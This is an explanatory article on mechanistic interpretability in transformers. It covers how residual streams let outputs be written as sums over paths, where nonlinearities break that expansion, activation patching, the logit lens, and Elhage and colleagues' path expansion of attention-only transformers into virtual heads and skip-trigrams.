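# Circuit analysis in transformers: turning a layered network into a graph of linear paths, and where this fails

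## How a transformer adds up its output

Circuit analysis is the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a particular behaviour and how those parts connect. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms that networks learn from data. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", credits it to the researcher Chris Olah and dates its first public use to a series of articles on vision networks that began in 2020. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended this work to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. They compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

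In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) consider a network's decision process understood if someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The work has to start by splitting the network into parts. The obvious parts of a transformer are convenient because each one adds its result to a shared running sum.

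### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Elhage and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The way it splits words can look odd. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph is split into "R" and "alph".

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers), in a table with one embedding per vocabulary entry. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is so small, the embedding has 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector of the same length that encodes the token's position. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains that this sum is the start of the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds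 its output to. Each token position has its own running total.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP layer. Each block and each MLP layer adds one vector to the residual stream, so the final vector is the starting embedding plus 24 updates. The stream does no processing itself, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. They saw hints that some components do this, including MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

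Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, running in parallel. A head multiplies the stream vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each with 64 numbers. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at the current or an earlier one, divided by the square root of 64. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, giving positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights are called the attention pattern. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the values, and a fourth matrix converts the result back into a 768-number vector for the stream.

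Textbooks usually describe attention as stacking the results of all the heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products gives exactly the same answer. Each head can therefore count as a separate term in the sum.

An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward layer) works on each position separately. One matrix expands the stream vector, typically to four times its length. An activation function then acts on each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and a second matrix returns the vector to its original length. If the stream has width d, the four attention matrices contain about 4d² weights per layer across all heads, and the two MLP matrices contain 8d², or about two thirds of the total.

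Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, one full layer turns the stream x into

x + heads(x) + MLP(x + heads(x))

The MLP's input already includes the outputs of the attention heads, so the last term in the sum is a function of the heads' term. This nesting causes most of the difficulty in circuit analysis.

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. Every layer adds another vector, so the stream tends to grow longer with depth, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this growth as the reason for normalising. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With N₁ and N₂ for the two normalisations in a layer, the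 full update is

m = x + heads(N₁(x))

new x = m + MLP(N₂(m))

The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream after each block, whereas GPT-2 normalises only the copy that each block takes as input. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) makes the same distinction between normalising the stream and normalising a branch. In GPT-2, the stream remains a plain sum, but the number that each block divides its input by still depends on everything in the stream at that position.

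After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which yields one number for every vocabulary entry. These numbers are the logits, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum with one contribution per component. For GPT-2 small that makes 157 terms: 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the starting embedding. (This sets aside biases, which are constants that the model adds along the way, and takes the final normalisation scale as given.)

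Some of the largest recent models no longer use a plain sum. The residual connection had kept its original form for about a decade when *mHC* (2025) proposed a modified version, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) still describes the GPT-2 arrangement, with a stream 2,880 numbers wide. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes several parallel streams, which the model mixes at every layer with weights that depend on the input. Kimi (2026), announcing the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3, describes a mechanism called Attention Residuals that retrieves earlier outputs selectively. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with this mechanism, in which each layer's input is a weighted sum of earlier outputs and the weights come from a softmax over depth. An analyst can recover a plain weighted sum by recording the mixing weights on one prompt and holding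 them constant, along with the other quantities the analysis already fixes.

### Which steps are linear

A function is linear if its output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of its outputs for each input. For f(x) = 3x, f(1 + 2) and f(1) + f(2) are both 9. Squaring is not linear, since (1 + 2)² is 9 while 1² + 2² is 5. A bilinear function has two inputs and is linear in each while the other stays constant. Multiplication is the standard example. Doubling one factor in 1 × 5 doubles the answer to 10, and doubling both quadruples it to 20. Here, a function counts as nonlinear if it is neither linear nor bilinear. Adding a bias also breaks linearity, but Elhage and colleagues absorb biases into the matrices by giving the residual stream one extra entry that always equals 1.

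| Step | Kind | Numerical test |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding | Linear | Tripling the final vector triples its product with the unembedding matrix |
| Value and output matrices of a head | Linear | With the attention pattern constant, tripling the stream triples the head's output |
| Attention score | Bilinear in the two stream vectors | Doubling one vector doubles the score; doubling both quadruples it |
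| Softmax | Nonlinear | Scores (1, 0) give weights 0.73 and 0.27; scores (2, 0) give 0.88 and 0.12 |
| MLP activation, here max(0, x) | Nonlinear | max(0, −1 + 2) is 1, but max(0, −1) + max(0, 2) is 2 |
| Normalisation | Nonlinear | (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same output, (−1, 1) |

The table rows for the value and output matrices and for the attention score apply to a head whose input has already been normalised, with the normalisation scale held constant. GPT-2's activation function is GELU, a smooth function similar to max(0, x), and it fails the test in the same way.

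An attention head thus moves information linearly but chooses which positions to move it from nonlinearly. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) observe in their class notes, *Formulation*, that softmax is the only obstacle to linearity inside the attention layer, so a transformer made only of attention layers becomes linear once its attention patterns are constant. MLP layers cannot be separated this way, because the activation function sits between the two matrices and acts on the information passing through them.

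### Circuits and the tests for them

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that, researchers propose, carries out a particular behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer responds to the mixture of the two and raises the logit of "Prize". No other components matter in this example. Real circuits are much messier, and researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest set of components that would produce the behaviour.

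Heads and neurons may also be the wrong units. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. A graph with one node per head can therefore represent the arithmetic exactly and still be hard to interpret.

The oldest way to test a proposed circuit is ablation, removing a component's output and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the model. Both methods are blunt because they remove whatever the component carries about any feature of the prompt. The activations for "The Colosseum is in", for example, encode that the text is English, that it is about a landmark and that a location should come next.

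Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with its saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts have the same language and form, so these can't explain the change.

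If we patch an activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't, we test whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, with random words as the alternative prompt, the necessity test identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings. The sufficiency test, applied to one component at a time, identifies only the neuron, because restoring "Nobel" without "Peace" doesn't bring the behaviour back.

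Researchers often measure how far an output has moved with the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". This measure suits a model whose output is a sum. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models encode causation, reduces it to a dot product between the final hidden vector and one fixed direction, so the contributions of all the components add. Contributions to a probability don't add this way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, so a patch that damages the model can look like one that helps it. They advise checking the two logits separately.

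The direct effect of a component is its effect on the output through the residual stream alone, with every later component held at its original value. Ferrando and colleagues compute a version of it, direct logit attribution, by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding vector of the token in question. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures it by swapping the component's contribution just before the final normalisation, so that the swap doesn't affect any other layer. Ordinary patching lets the later layers recompute and so gives the total effect. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

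A component with a large direct effect can have a small total effect, because later components sometimes compensate when an experimenter ablates it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which later components replaced about 70% of the missing contribution from an important head.

### Layers multiply, paths add

Ordinary numbers are enough to show how such effects travel. Suppose the stream is a single number x. The first layer adds a times its input, and the second adds b times its input. The first layer then multiplies the stream by (1 + a) and the second by (1 + b), and

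(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

The left side has one factor per layer, and the right side has one term for each path: skipping both layers, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. With x = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 2, the left side is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and the right side is 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5.

Ablating the first layer lowers the output from 4.5 to 3. The term a accounts for 0.5 of this drop, which is the first layer's direct effect. The term ab accounts for the other 1, which is its indirect effect through the second layer. These effects appear as separate terms only when the product is expanded into a sum. The same expansion works for matrices if their order is kept, and Elhage and colleagues based their path expansion of attention-only transformers on it.

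Adding up the paths separately works only for linear layers. Suppose the input x is −1. The first layer multiplies its input by −2 and so adds 2, which brings the stream to 1. The second layer then adds max(0, stream), which is 1, for a final output of 2. Following the four paths separately gives −1 for the straight path, 2 for the first layer, max(0, −1) = 0 for the second layer and max(0, 2) = 2 for the two together. These add up to 3 instead of 2 because the second layer acts on the sum of its inputs, and its output can't be split into a separate part for each input.

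In this example, the second layer multiplied its input by 1, so we can work around the problem by freezing the multiplier at 1 and treating the layer as linear. The paths then sum to −1 + 2 − 1 + 2 = 2, which is correct. But the frozen version can still get interventions wrong. If we remove the first layer, the real network outputs −1, while the frozen version predicts −2.

This problem arises in every layer of a real transformer, in the attention patterns, normalisation scales and MLP activations. To write the output as a sum over paths, researchers have to freeze these quantities, replace them or explain them separately. In each case, they also have to establish how much of the original model's behaviour the resulting graph still describes.

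## Residual networks read as collections of paths, 2016 to 2021

The path view started with image classifiers. In a residual network, or ResNet, each block adds its output to its input, just as transformer layers do. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed treating such a network as a collection of paths instead of one very deep model.

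Call the input y₀ and the blocks f₁, f₂ and f₃. Substituting each block's formula into the next gives

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

Data can go through each block or around it, so three blocks give eight paths and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Veit and colleagues called this description of the network the unraveled view. Their main test network had 54 blocks, which gives about 18 quadrillion paths. If we write out y₃ in full, y₀ appears eight times, once per path. But the sum has only four terms, because f₂ and f₃ each take a sum as input, and we can't split their outputs into one term per path unless the functions are linear.

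### Deleting and shuffling blocks

If the paths are fairly independent, the network should still work without some of them. Veit and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the 54-block ResNet normally, then deleted one block at a time, leaving its skip connection (the route around the block) in place. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections.

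Deleting any one layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance, while deleting one block from the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where deletion raised the error modestly. A 200-layer ResNet trained on the larger ImageNet dataset behaved similarly. Veit and colleagues argued that the ResNet kept working because deleting a block leaves half of its paths intact, whereas deleting a VGG layer breaks its only path.

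They then deleted several blocks at once, and the error rose smoothly. Deleting ten blocks leaves about one path in a thousand, and it raised the error from about 6% to around 20%. Deleting 20 blocks severely reduced performance. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually, even though this put some late processing steps before early ones.

It is less clear that paths explain these results. In the reviews published by NIPS (2016), which accepted the paper, one reviewer offered the simpler explanation that each block's output is small compared with the running sum, so losing one changes little. The reviewer had run experiments on deep ResNets that confirmed the outputs were small. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, suggested that successive layers refine their estimates of the same features instead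 of computing new ones. Such a network would also tolerate losing one refinement or having two in the wrong order. The deletion results fit all three accounts and don't favour any.

Transformers show a similar tolerance, mostly away from the first layers. *No Free Swap* (2026) swaps pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and measures how much the output distribution changes, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Most pairs within layers 3 to 12 scored below 0.10, while every pair that included the first or last layer scored above 2. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that in a 36-layer model, skipping or repeating a run of layers that crosses layer 6 destroys accuracy. Skipping layers after layer 25 is roughly harmless, and running layers 18 to 22 twice helps slightly.

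### Which paths carry the gradient

Most of the 2ⁿ paths go through about half the blocks, because there are far more ways to choose half the blocks than to choose nearly all or nearly none. In the 54-block network, more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. To find which lengths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust each weight. They ran images through the whole network, then sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen blocks and around the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each length k.

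The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. Multiplying its average size at each length by the number of paths of that length showed that almost all of the gradient came from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

To test whether the longer paths were needed, they trained a new network using only 23 random blocks for each batch of images, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that training doesn't need all 54 blocks at once, but weaker evidence about individual paths, because every training step still ran a 23-block network whose blocks acted on sums.

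The gradient measurement itself stands on firmer mathematical ground than the deletion argument. As another of the NIPS reviewers noticed, gradients really are sums over exponentially many paths. By the chain rule, the derivative of the three-block network is

(1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

where each derivative takes its value at the activations that occurred on that input. For vectors these are matrices, and the product expands into eight terms, one per path. The derivatives are constants once the input is fixed, so this is the same move as freezing a nonlinear layer's multiplier.

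### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020) examined the running sum partway through a language model. The method, called the logit lens, applies the model's final step early. It takes the residual stream after a middle layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get the top predictions. These are roughly what the model would output if all the later layers were deleted, so the method is closely related to Veit and colleagues' experiment.

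In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the top guesses from the earliest layers were often nonsense. Those from somewhat later layers were words of the right type, and the guesses then improved and gradually approached the final prediction. For example, after "model with 175", a middle layer's top guess was "million", the final prediction was a comma, and the correct word was "billion". The input token almost never appeared as a top guess, even after the first layer.

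Predictions sometimes improved abruptly. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but it became the top prediction only in the last few layers. The model must have kept enough information about the earlier "plasma" to copy it, in a form the lens did not show.

A transformer doesn't have to use the same coordinates in every layer, and one that rotated its vectors between layers could compute the same function while making the logit lens useless. nostalgebraist argues that the lens works because each layer adds to a running sum, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and because weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) encourages many small changes over a few large ones. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to produce plausible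 predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that how a model represents features can drift between layers.

Elhage and colleagues used the same additive structure but doubted that the residual stream was the right thing to study. They preferred to multiply out the weights and see how each head and neuron affects the logits.

### Paths through attention heads

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) worked out the path expansion for networks made of attention layers. They wanted to know what happens to attention as networks get deeper, rather than to interpret a model. They found that without skip connections or MLP layers, attention erases the differences between tokens.

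Let X be a matrix with one row per token. A head h turns X into P_h X W_h, where P_h is its attention pattern and W_h is the product of its value and output matrices. P_h mixes the rows, and W_h acts on each row separately. Without skip connections, a layer's output is the sum of this expression over its heads. Feeding one layer into the next gives a term for every pair of heads:

P_h₂ P_h₁ X W_h₁ W_h₂

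A network with L layers of H heads has H^L paths, each using one head per layer. To include skip connections, Dong and colleagues added an imaginary head 0 to every layer, with both of its matrices equal to the identity. This raises the number of paths to (H + 1)^L, which is about 23 trillion for an attention-only network with GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads.

This is a sum with one term per path, unlike the unraveled view, but it holds only for the attention patterns that occurred on a given input. Removing a head can change later attention patterns, and with them paths that never went through that head.

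The expansion helped prove the paper's main result, called rank collapse. An attention pattern averages over positions, which makes the rows more alike. As the rows become more alike, so do the patterns at different positions, and the rows converge faster. Under the conditions of the theorem, the difference remaining after a layer is at most a constant times the cube of the difference before it. With a constant of 1, a difference of 0.1 falls to at most 0.001 after one layer and one billionth after two.

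Skip connections can prevent this, because one path skips every layer and preserves the original differences. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from the trained language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the rows rapidly became nearly identical in all three.

They also tested paths of different lengths in small six-layer models trained to memorise random labels, sort letters or find which points lie on the boundary of a set. For each length, they sampled paths and computed the answer from the sum of their outputs alone. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that the transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths.

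I think the word "short" can mislead here. In their formula, a path through one head in layer six moves information through that head alone, but it still uses an attention pattern that the first five layers helped to set. Computing where to move information from may therefore take the whole depth of the network.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that Dong and colleagues had derived the same structure as their own path expansion, and saw their contribution as using that structure to interpret models.

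### Three graphs that look alike

Adding an MLP layer is enough to break the sum over paths. Write Id for the function that returns its input unchanged, and ∘ for applying the function on the right first. One transformer layer, ignoring normalisation, is then

(MLP + Id)∘(Att + Id) = MLP∘(Att + Id) + Att + Id

The right side has three terms, and the first cannot be split in two because the MLP is nonlinear. The post *the residual expansion*, on the online forum LessWrong, did split it, writing the layer as MLP∘Att + MLP + Att + Id, and extended the pattern to whole transformers. Joseph Miller, an interpretability researcher, pointed out the error in the comments, and the post's author accepted the correction.

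For example, suppose x = 1, attention adds −3x, and the MLP adds max(0, stream). After attention the stream is −2, so the MLP adds nothing and the output is −2. The four-term version incorrectly gives 1 − 3 + 1 + 0 = −1, because it applies the MLP to x and to attention's output separately.

Two other ways of drawing the network are correct, and people easily confuse them with the sum over paths:

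| Graph | The two-block output | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over paths | MLP(Att(x)) + MLP(x) + Att(x) + x | Only if the MLP is linear |
| Factorised graph | x + a + m, with a = Att(x) and m = MLP(x + a) | Always |
| Tree | MLP(Att(x₃) + x₂) + Att(x₁) + x₀, with all four inputs equal to x | Always |

In deeper networks, the sum over paths requires every block that reads another block's output to be linear. *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) showed that when blocks are smooth and their outputs small, it can be replaced by a sum in which the term for two blocks is the derivative of the later block, taken at the original input, times the earlier block's output. Suppose the stream starts at 1, the first block adds 0.1x and the second adds 0.1x². The true output is 1.221. Passing only the first block's output, 0.1, through the second block gives a path term of 0.001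 and a total of 1.201. Using the derivative instead gives a term of 0.02 and a total of 1.22. Terms for three or more blocks involve higher derivatives and are much harder to interpret.

In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed exact terms for trained ResNets by running them with every possible subset of blocks switched on. That took 256 runs per image for the eight blocks of ResNet-18 and 65,536 for the 16 blocks of ResNet-34. Their term for a pair of blocks is the output with both on, minus the outputs with each on alone, plus the output with neither on. In the attention and MLP example, this term is −2 − (−2) − 2 + 1 = −1, whereas the path through both blocks contributes 0. If the blocks were linear, the term would equal the path's contribution.

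These terms added up to the network's output to numerical precision. Their squared size was largest for groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34, more than half of each network's blocks. So the fact that short paths carry the gradient in training doesn't show that the output depends on only a few blocks at a time. The two measurements also differ because gradients describe small changes around normal activations, while switching off most of a network moves its activations far from normal.

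The factorised graph avoids the problem by splitting only a block's input, not its output. The input is always a sum of earlier outputs, and each of those outputs has an edge to the block. If we count each attention block, each MLP layer, the embedding and the output of GPT-2 small as one node each, the graph has 325 edges.

The tree gives each component that reads an output its own copy of everything upstream. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines it this way, so each path has its own copy of the input. In the example, changing x₃ to 0 alters only the path through attention and then the MLP. The MLP receives 1 instead of −2, and the output rises from −2 to −1. Path patching, a family of intervention experiments, uses both the factorised graph and the tree.

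The LessWrong post's author asked what use the unraveled view was if the output isn't a sum of the paths. Miller answered that it lets researchers test which paths matter for a behaviour. The drawback is the number of paths, which is about 17 million for GPT-2 small's 24 blocks, even without counting heads or token positions separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) leaves out tree experiments because the exponential growth in paths often makes them impractical.

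## Expanding attention-only transformers into sums of paths, 2021

MLP layers prevent the expansion into a sum over paths, so Elhage and colleagues studied transformers without them. Their models had zero, one or two attention layers between the embedding and the unembedding.

Elhage and colleagues called leaving out the MLPs a major weakness of the work, and explained that they had made much less progress on MLP layers than on attention heads. They regarded their other simplifications as superficial. Their equations omit biases, which in an attention-only model mostly add constants to the logits. The trained models did use layer normalisation, but the equations omit it because most of it is a fixed linear step that can be merged into the neighbouring weights, leaving a scale factor that varies with the input.

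Unusually, the models added position vectors only to the inputs of the query and key matrices, whereas GPT-2 adds them to the residual stream. Position could therefore affect where a head attended, but everything that travels along a path starts out as a token embedding, which keeps the terms simple. Most of the models had 12 heads per layer and a stream 768 numbers wide, the same as GPT-2 small.

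### A head as two matrices

A head applies no nonlinear function between its value matrix W_V and its output matrix W_O, so only their product matters. Elhage and colleagues call it W_OV. The query and key matrices also appear only as a product, W_QK, which turns a pair of stream vectors into an attention score.

Merging the matrices would be a bad way to run a model. W_OV has 589,824 entries, six times as many as W_O and W_V together. But it shows more clearly what a head does, which Elhage and colleagues write as

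h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x

Here x is the whole residual stream, with one vector per position, and A is the attention pattern. In a tensor product, written ⊗, the matrix on the left mixes positions and the matrix on the right transforms the vector at each position separately. The two steps can happen in either order, just as averaging two vectors and then doubling the result is the same as doubling both and then averaging.

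For the same reason, two such steps in a row combine in a simple way:

(A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = (AC) ⊗ (BD)

The position matrices multiply each other, and so do the vector matrices. If a step doesn't move anything between positions, its position matrix, written on the left, is the identity matrix, Id. This is true of embedding and unembedding, which use the vector matrices W_E and W_U.

### Zero, one and two layers

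With no layers at all, the model looks up a token's embedding and immediately converts it into logits:

T = W_U W_E

This is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. Since the model sees only the current token, the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. The same term appears in the expansion of every larger transformer, where Elhage and colleagues call it the direct path. Other paths in those models also contribute to the bigram statistics, so the direct path doesn't have to represent all of them. It often seems to cover pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

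One attention layer adds a factor in the middle. If W_h is the W_OV matrix of head h, then

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A_h ⊗ W_h) (Id ⊗ W_E)

The Id inside the middle bracket is the residual connection. Multiplying out gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A_h ⊗ (W_U W_h W_E)

With 12 heads there are 13 paths: the direct path and one through each head. In each head's term, A_h determines which positions information comes from, and W_U W_h W_E determines how a token at one of those positions changes the logits.

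A second attention layer adds another bracket. For a head g in the first layer and a head h in the second, the expansion has these terms:

| Path | Term | Number with 12 heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | Id ⊗ W_U W_E | 1 |
| One head, in either layer | A_h ⊗ (W_U W_h W_E) | 24 |
| First-layer head g, then second-layer head h | A_h A_g ⊗ (W_U W_h W_g W_E) | 144 |

The total is 169, or 13 × 13. Ferrando and colleagues give the same expansion with the matrices in the opposite order, because they write stream vectors as rows instead of columns.

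In the last kind of path, which is new, head g moves information to one position and head h then moves it to another. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head because its term has the same form as an ordinary head's, with attention pattern A_h A_g and W_OV matrix W_h W_g. The product of two attention patterns is always a valid attention pattern because, as Dong and colleagues note in their proof, multiplying matrices whose rows are positive weights summing to one gives another such matrix.

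For example, suppose two heads each put 90% of their attention on the previous token. Together they form a virtual head that puts at least 81% on the token two back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads may already do this. In principle, a head that attends to the start of the previous clause and a head that attends to the subject of a clause could combine to attend to the subject of the previous clause.

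The first head's output can also feed the second head's queries or keys. This changes the pattern A_h but doesn't add any terms to the sum.

### A worked example

Suppose the stream has three positions and holds a single number at each one: 1, 2 and 4. Head 1 attends to the previous token and multiplies what it finds by 0.5. The first token has no predecessor, so there the head attends to the token itself. Head 2, in the next layer, always attends to token 1 and multiplies by 2. The four paths ending at token 3 are:

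| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 4 |
| Head 1 | 0.5 × 2 (from token 2) | 1 |
| Head 2 | 2 × 1 (from token 1) | 2 |
| Head 1, then head 2 | 2 × 0.5 × 1 (from token 1) | 1 |

They add up to 8, the same answer as running the layers in order. Head 1 adds 0.5, 0.5 and 1 to the three positions, which brings the stream to 1.5, 2.5 and 5. Head 2 then reads 1.5 from token 1, doubles it to 3 and adds it to the 5 at token 3.

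Head 1 contributes to token 3 in two ways. It copies from token 2 directly, and it changes the value at token 1, which head 2 then reads. The second path is the virtual head, which is easy to miss here.

### Freezing the attention patterns

The attention patterns in these equations depend on the input. To show that it still makes sense to study the paths separately, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. In the first run, we record every head's attention pattern. In the second, we feed in the same text but force each head to use its recorded pattern instead of computing a new one. The output is identical, but every remaining step multiplies by a constant matrix, so the logits are now a linear function of the tokens.

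In the worked example, call the three starting values x₁, x₂ and x₃. With the patterns frozen, the output at token 3 is

3x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃

The coefficient of x₁ is 3 because two paths start at token 1, with factors of 2 and 1. In a real model, each x is a token and each coefficient is a matrix that converts the token into logits. A token's contribution depends only on which token it is and how much attention it receives.

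Freezing also separates the input-dependent part of the model from the fixed part. Dong and colleagues had observed that only the position-mixing side of a path depends on the input. The matrix on the other side, such as W_U W_h W_E, is the same for every text, so researchers can calculate it once from the weights.

But the frozen model is exact only for the text that produced the patterns. Suppose head 2 always attends to the position with the smallest value. After head 1, the stream is 1.5, 2.5 and 5, so head 2 attends to token 1. If we change the first token's value from 1 to 3, the frozen formula gives 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. In the real model, head 1 brings the stream to 4.5, 3.5 and 5. Head 2 then switches to token 2, where the value is now smallest, and reads 3.5, so the output is 5 + 7 = 12.

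With the attention pattern frozen, we can therefore see what a head moved, but not why it attended where it did. Elhage and colleagues study that question separately by expanding the attention scores.

### Virtual weights

Elhage and colleagues call products like those in these terms virtual weights. Layers communicate only by adding to the stream and reading from it, so multiplying one layer's output weights by another layer's input weights gives the strength of the direct connection between them, even if many layers lie in between. For example, suppose one component writes the vector (1, 2) to the stream. A component that reads with the weights (3, −1) receives 3 − 2 = 1. A component that reads with (2, −1) receives 2 − 2 = 0, so nothing passes to it directly from the first component.

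Virtual weights don't change if we rotate the stream and adjust every matrix to match, because the rotation cancels when one matrix multiplies the next. The rotation changes all the numbers in the stream but not the model's behavior.

Virtual weights also give a rough measure of whether two heads form a meaningful virtual head. Each head reads and writes only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so one head can easily read little of what another writes. Elhage and colleagues define the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They divide the size of W_h W_g by the product of the sizes of W_h and W_g, then subtract the value expected for random matrices. Most pairs of heads score much lower than random matrices of the same shape would.

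In a model with MLPs, virtual weights can extend the expansion only as far as the activation function. If W_I is the first matrix of an MLP layer, then in a one-layer transformer W_I W_E gives the direct effect of each token on each neuron's input, and W_I W_h W_E gives the effect of a token that head h attends to. Virtual weights apply again after the activation function, where multiplying the last MLP's output matrix by W_U shows which logits each neuron raises.

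### Skip-trigrams

In a one-layer model, every path starts and ends with tokens, so all the weights have a direct interpretation. Each head has two tables. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score for each pair of tokens. The OV circuit, W_U W_h W_E, gives the effect of an attended token on each logit.

Combining an entry from each table gives a pattern of three tokens: an earlier source token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because the source can be any distance back. In one example, the source is "Israel", the current token is "K" and the predicted next token is "nes", from "Knesset", Israel's parliament. They searched the tables for large entries to find such patterns.

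Most of the patterns they found involved copying. A head attends to a token that could plausibly come next and raises that token's probability. This is a simple way to use context, since words that have appeared in a text tend to appear again. Some heads handle words that the tokeniser splits. When the current token is "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph". A few heads depend mainly on position, for example by attending to the current or previous token whatever it is.

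Elhage and colleagues counted the copying heads using the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If an eigenvalue of W_U W_h W_E is positive, some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, which could be a group of plural nouns or different spellings of one word. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which matched what the researchers saw when they read the tables directly.

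This is strong evidence of copying, but it isn't proof. Consider an OV circuit for a vocabulary of two tokens:

| | Effect on logit of A | Effect on logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to A | −1 | −2 |
| Attend to B | 3 | 4 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to A lowers A's own logit. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this but still used the measure as a summary.

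### "Keep in bay"

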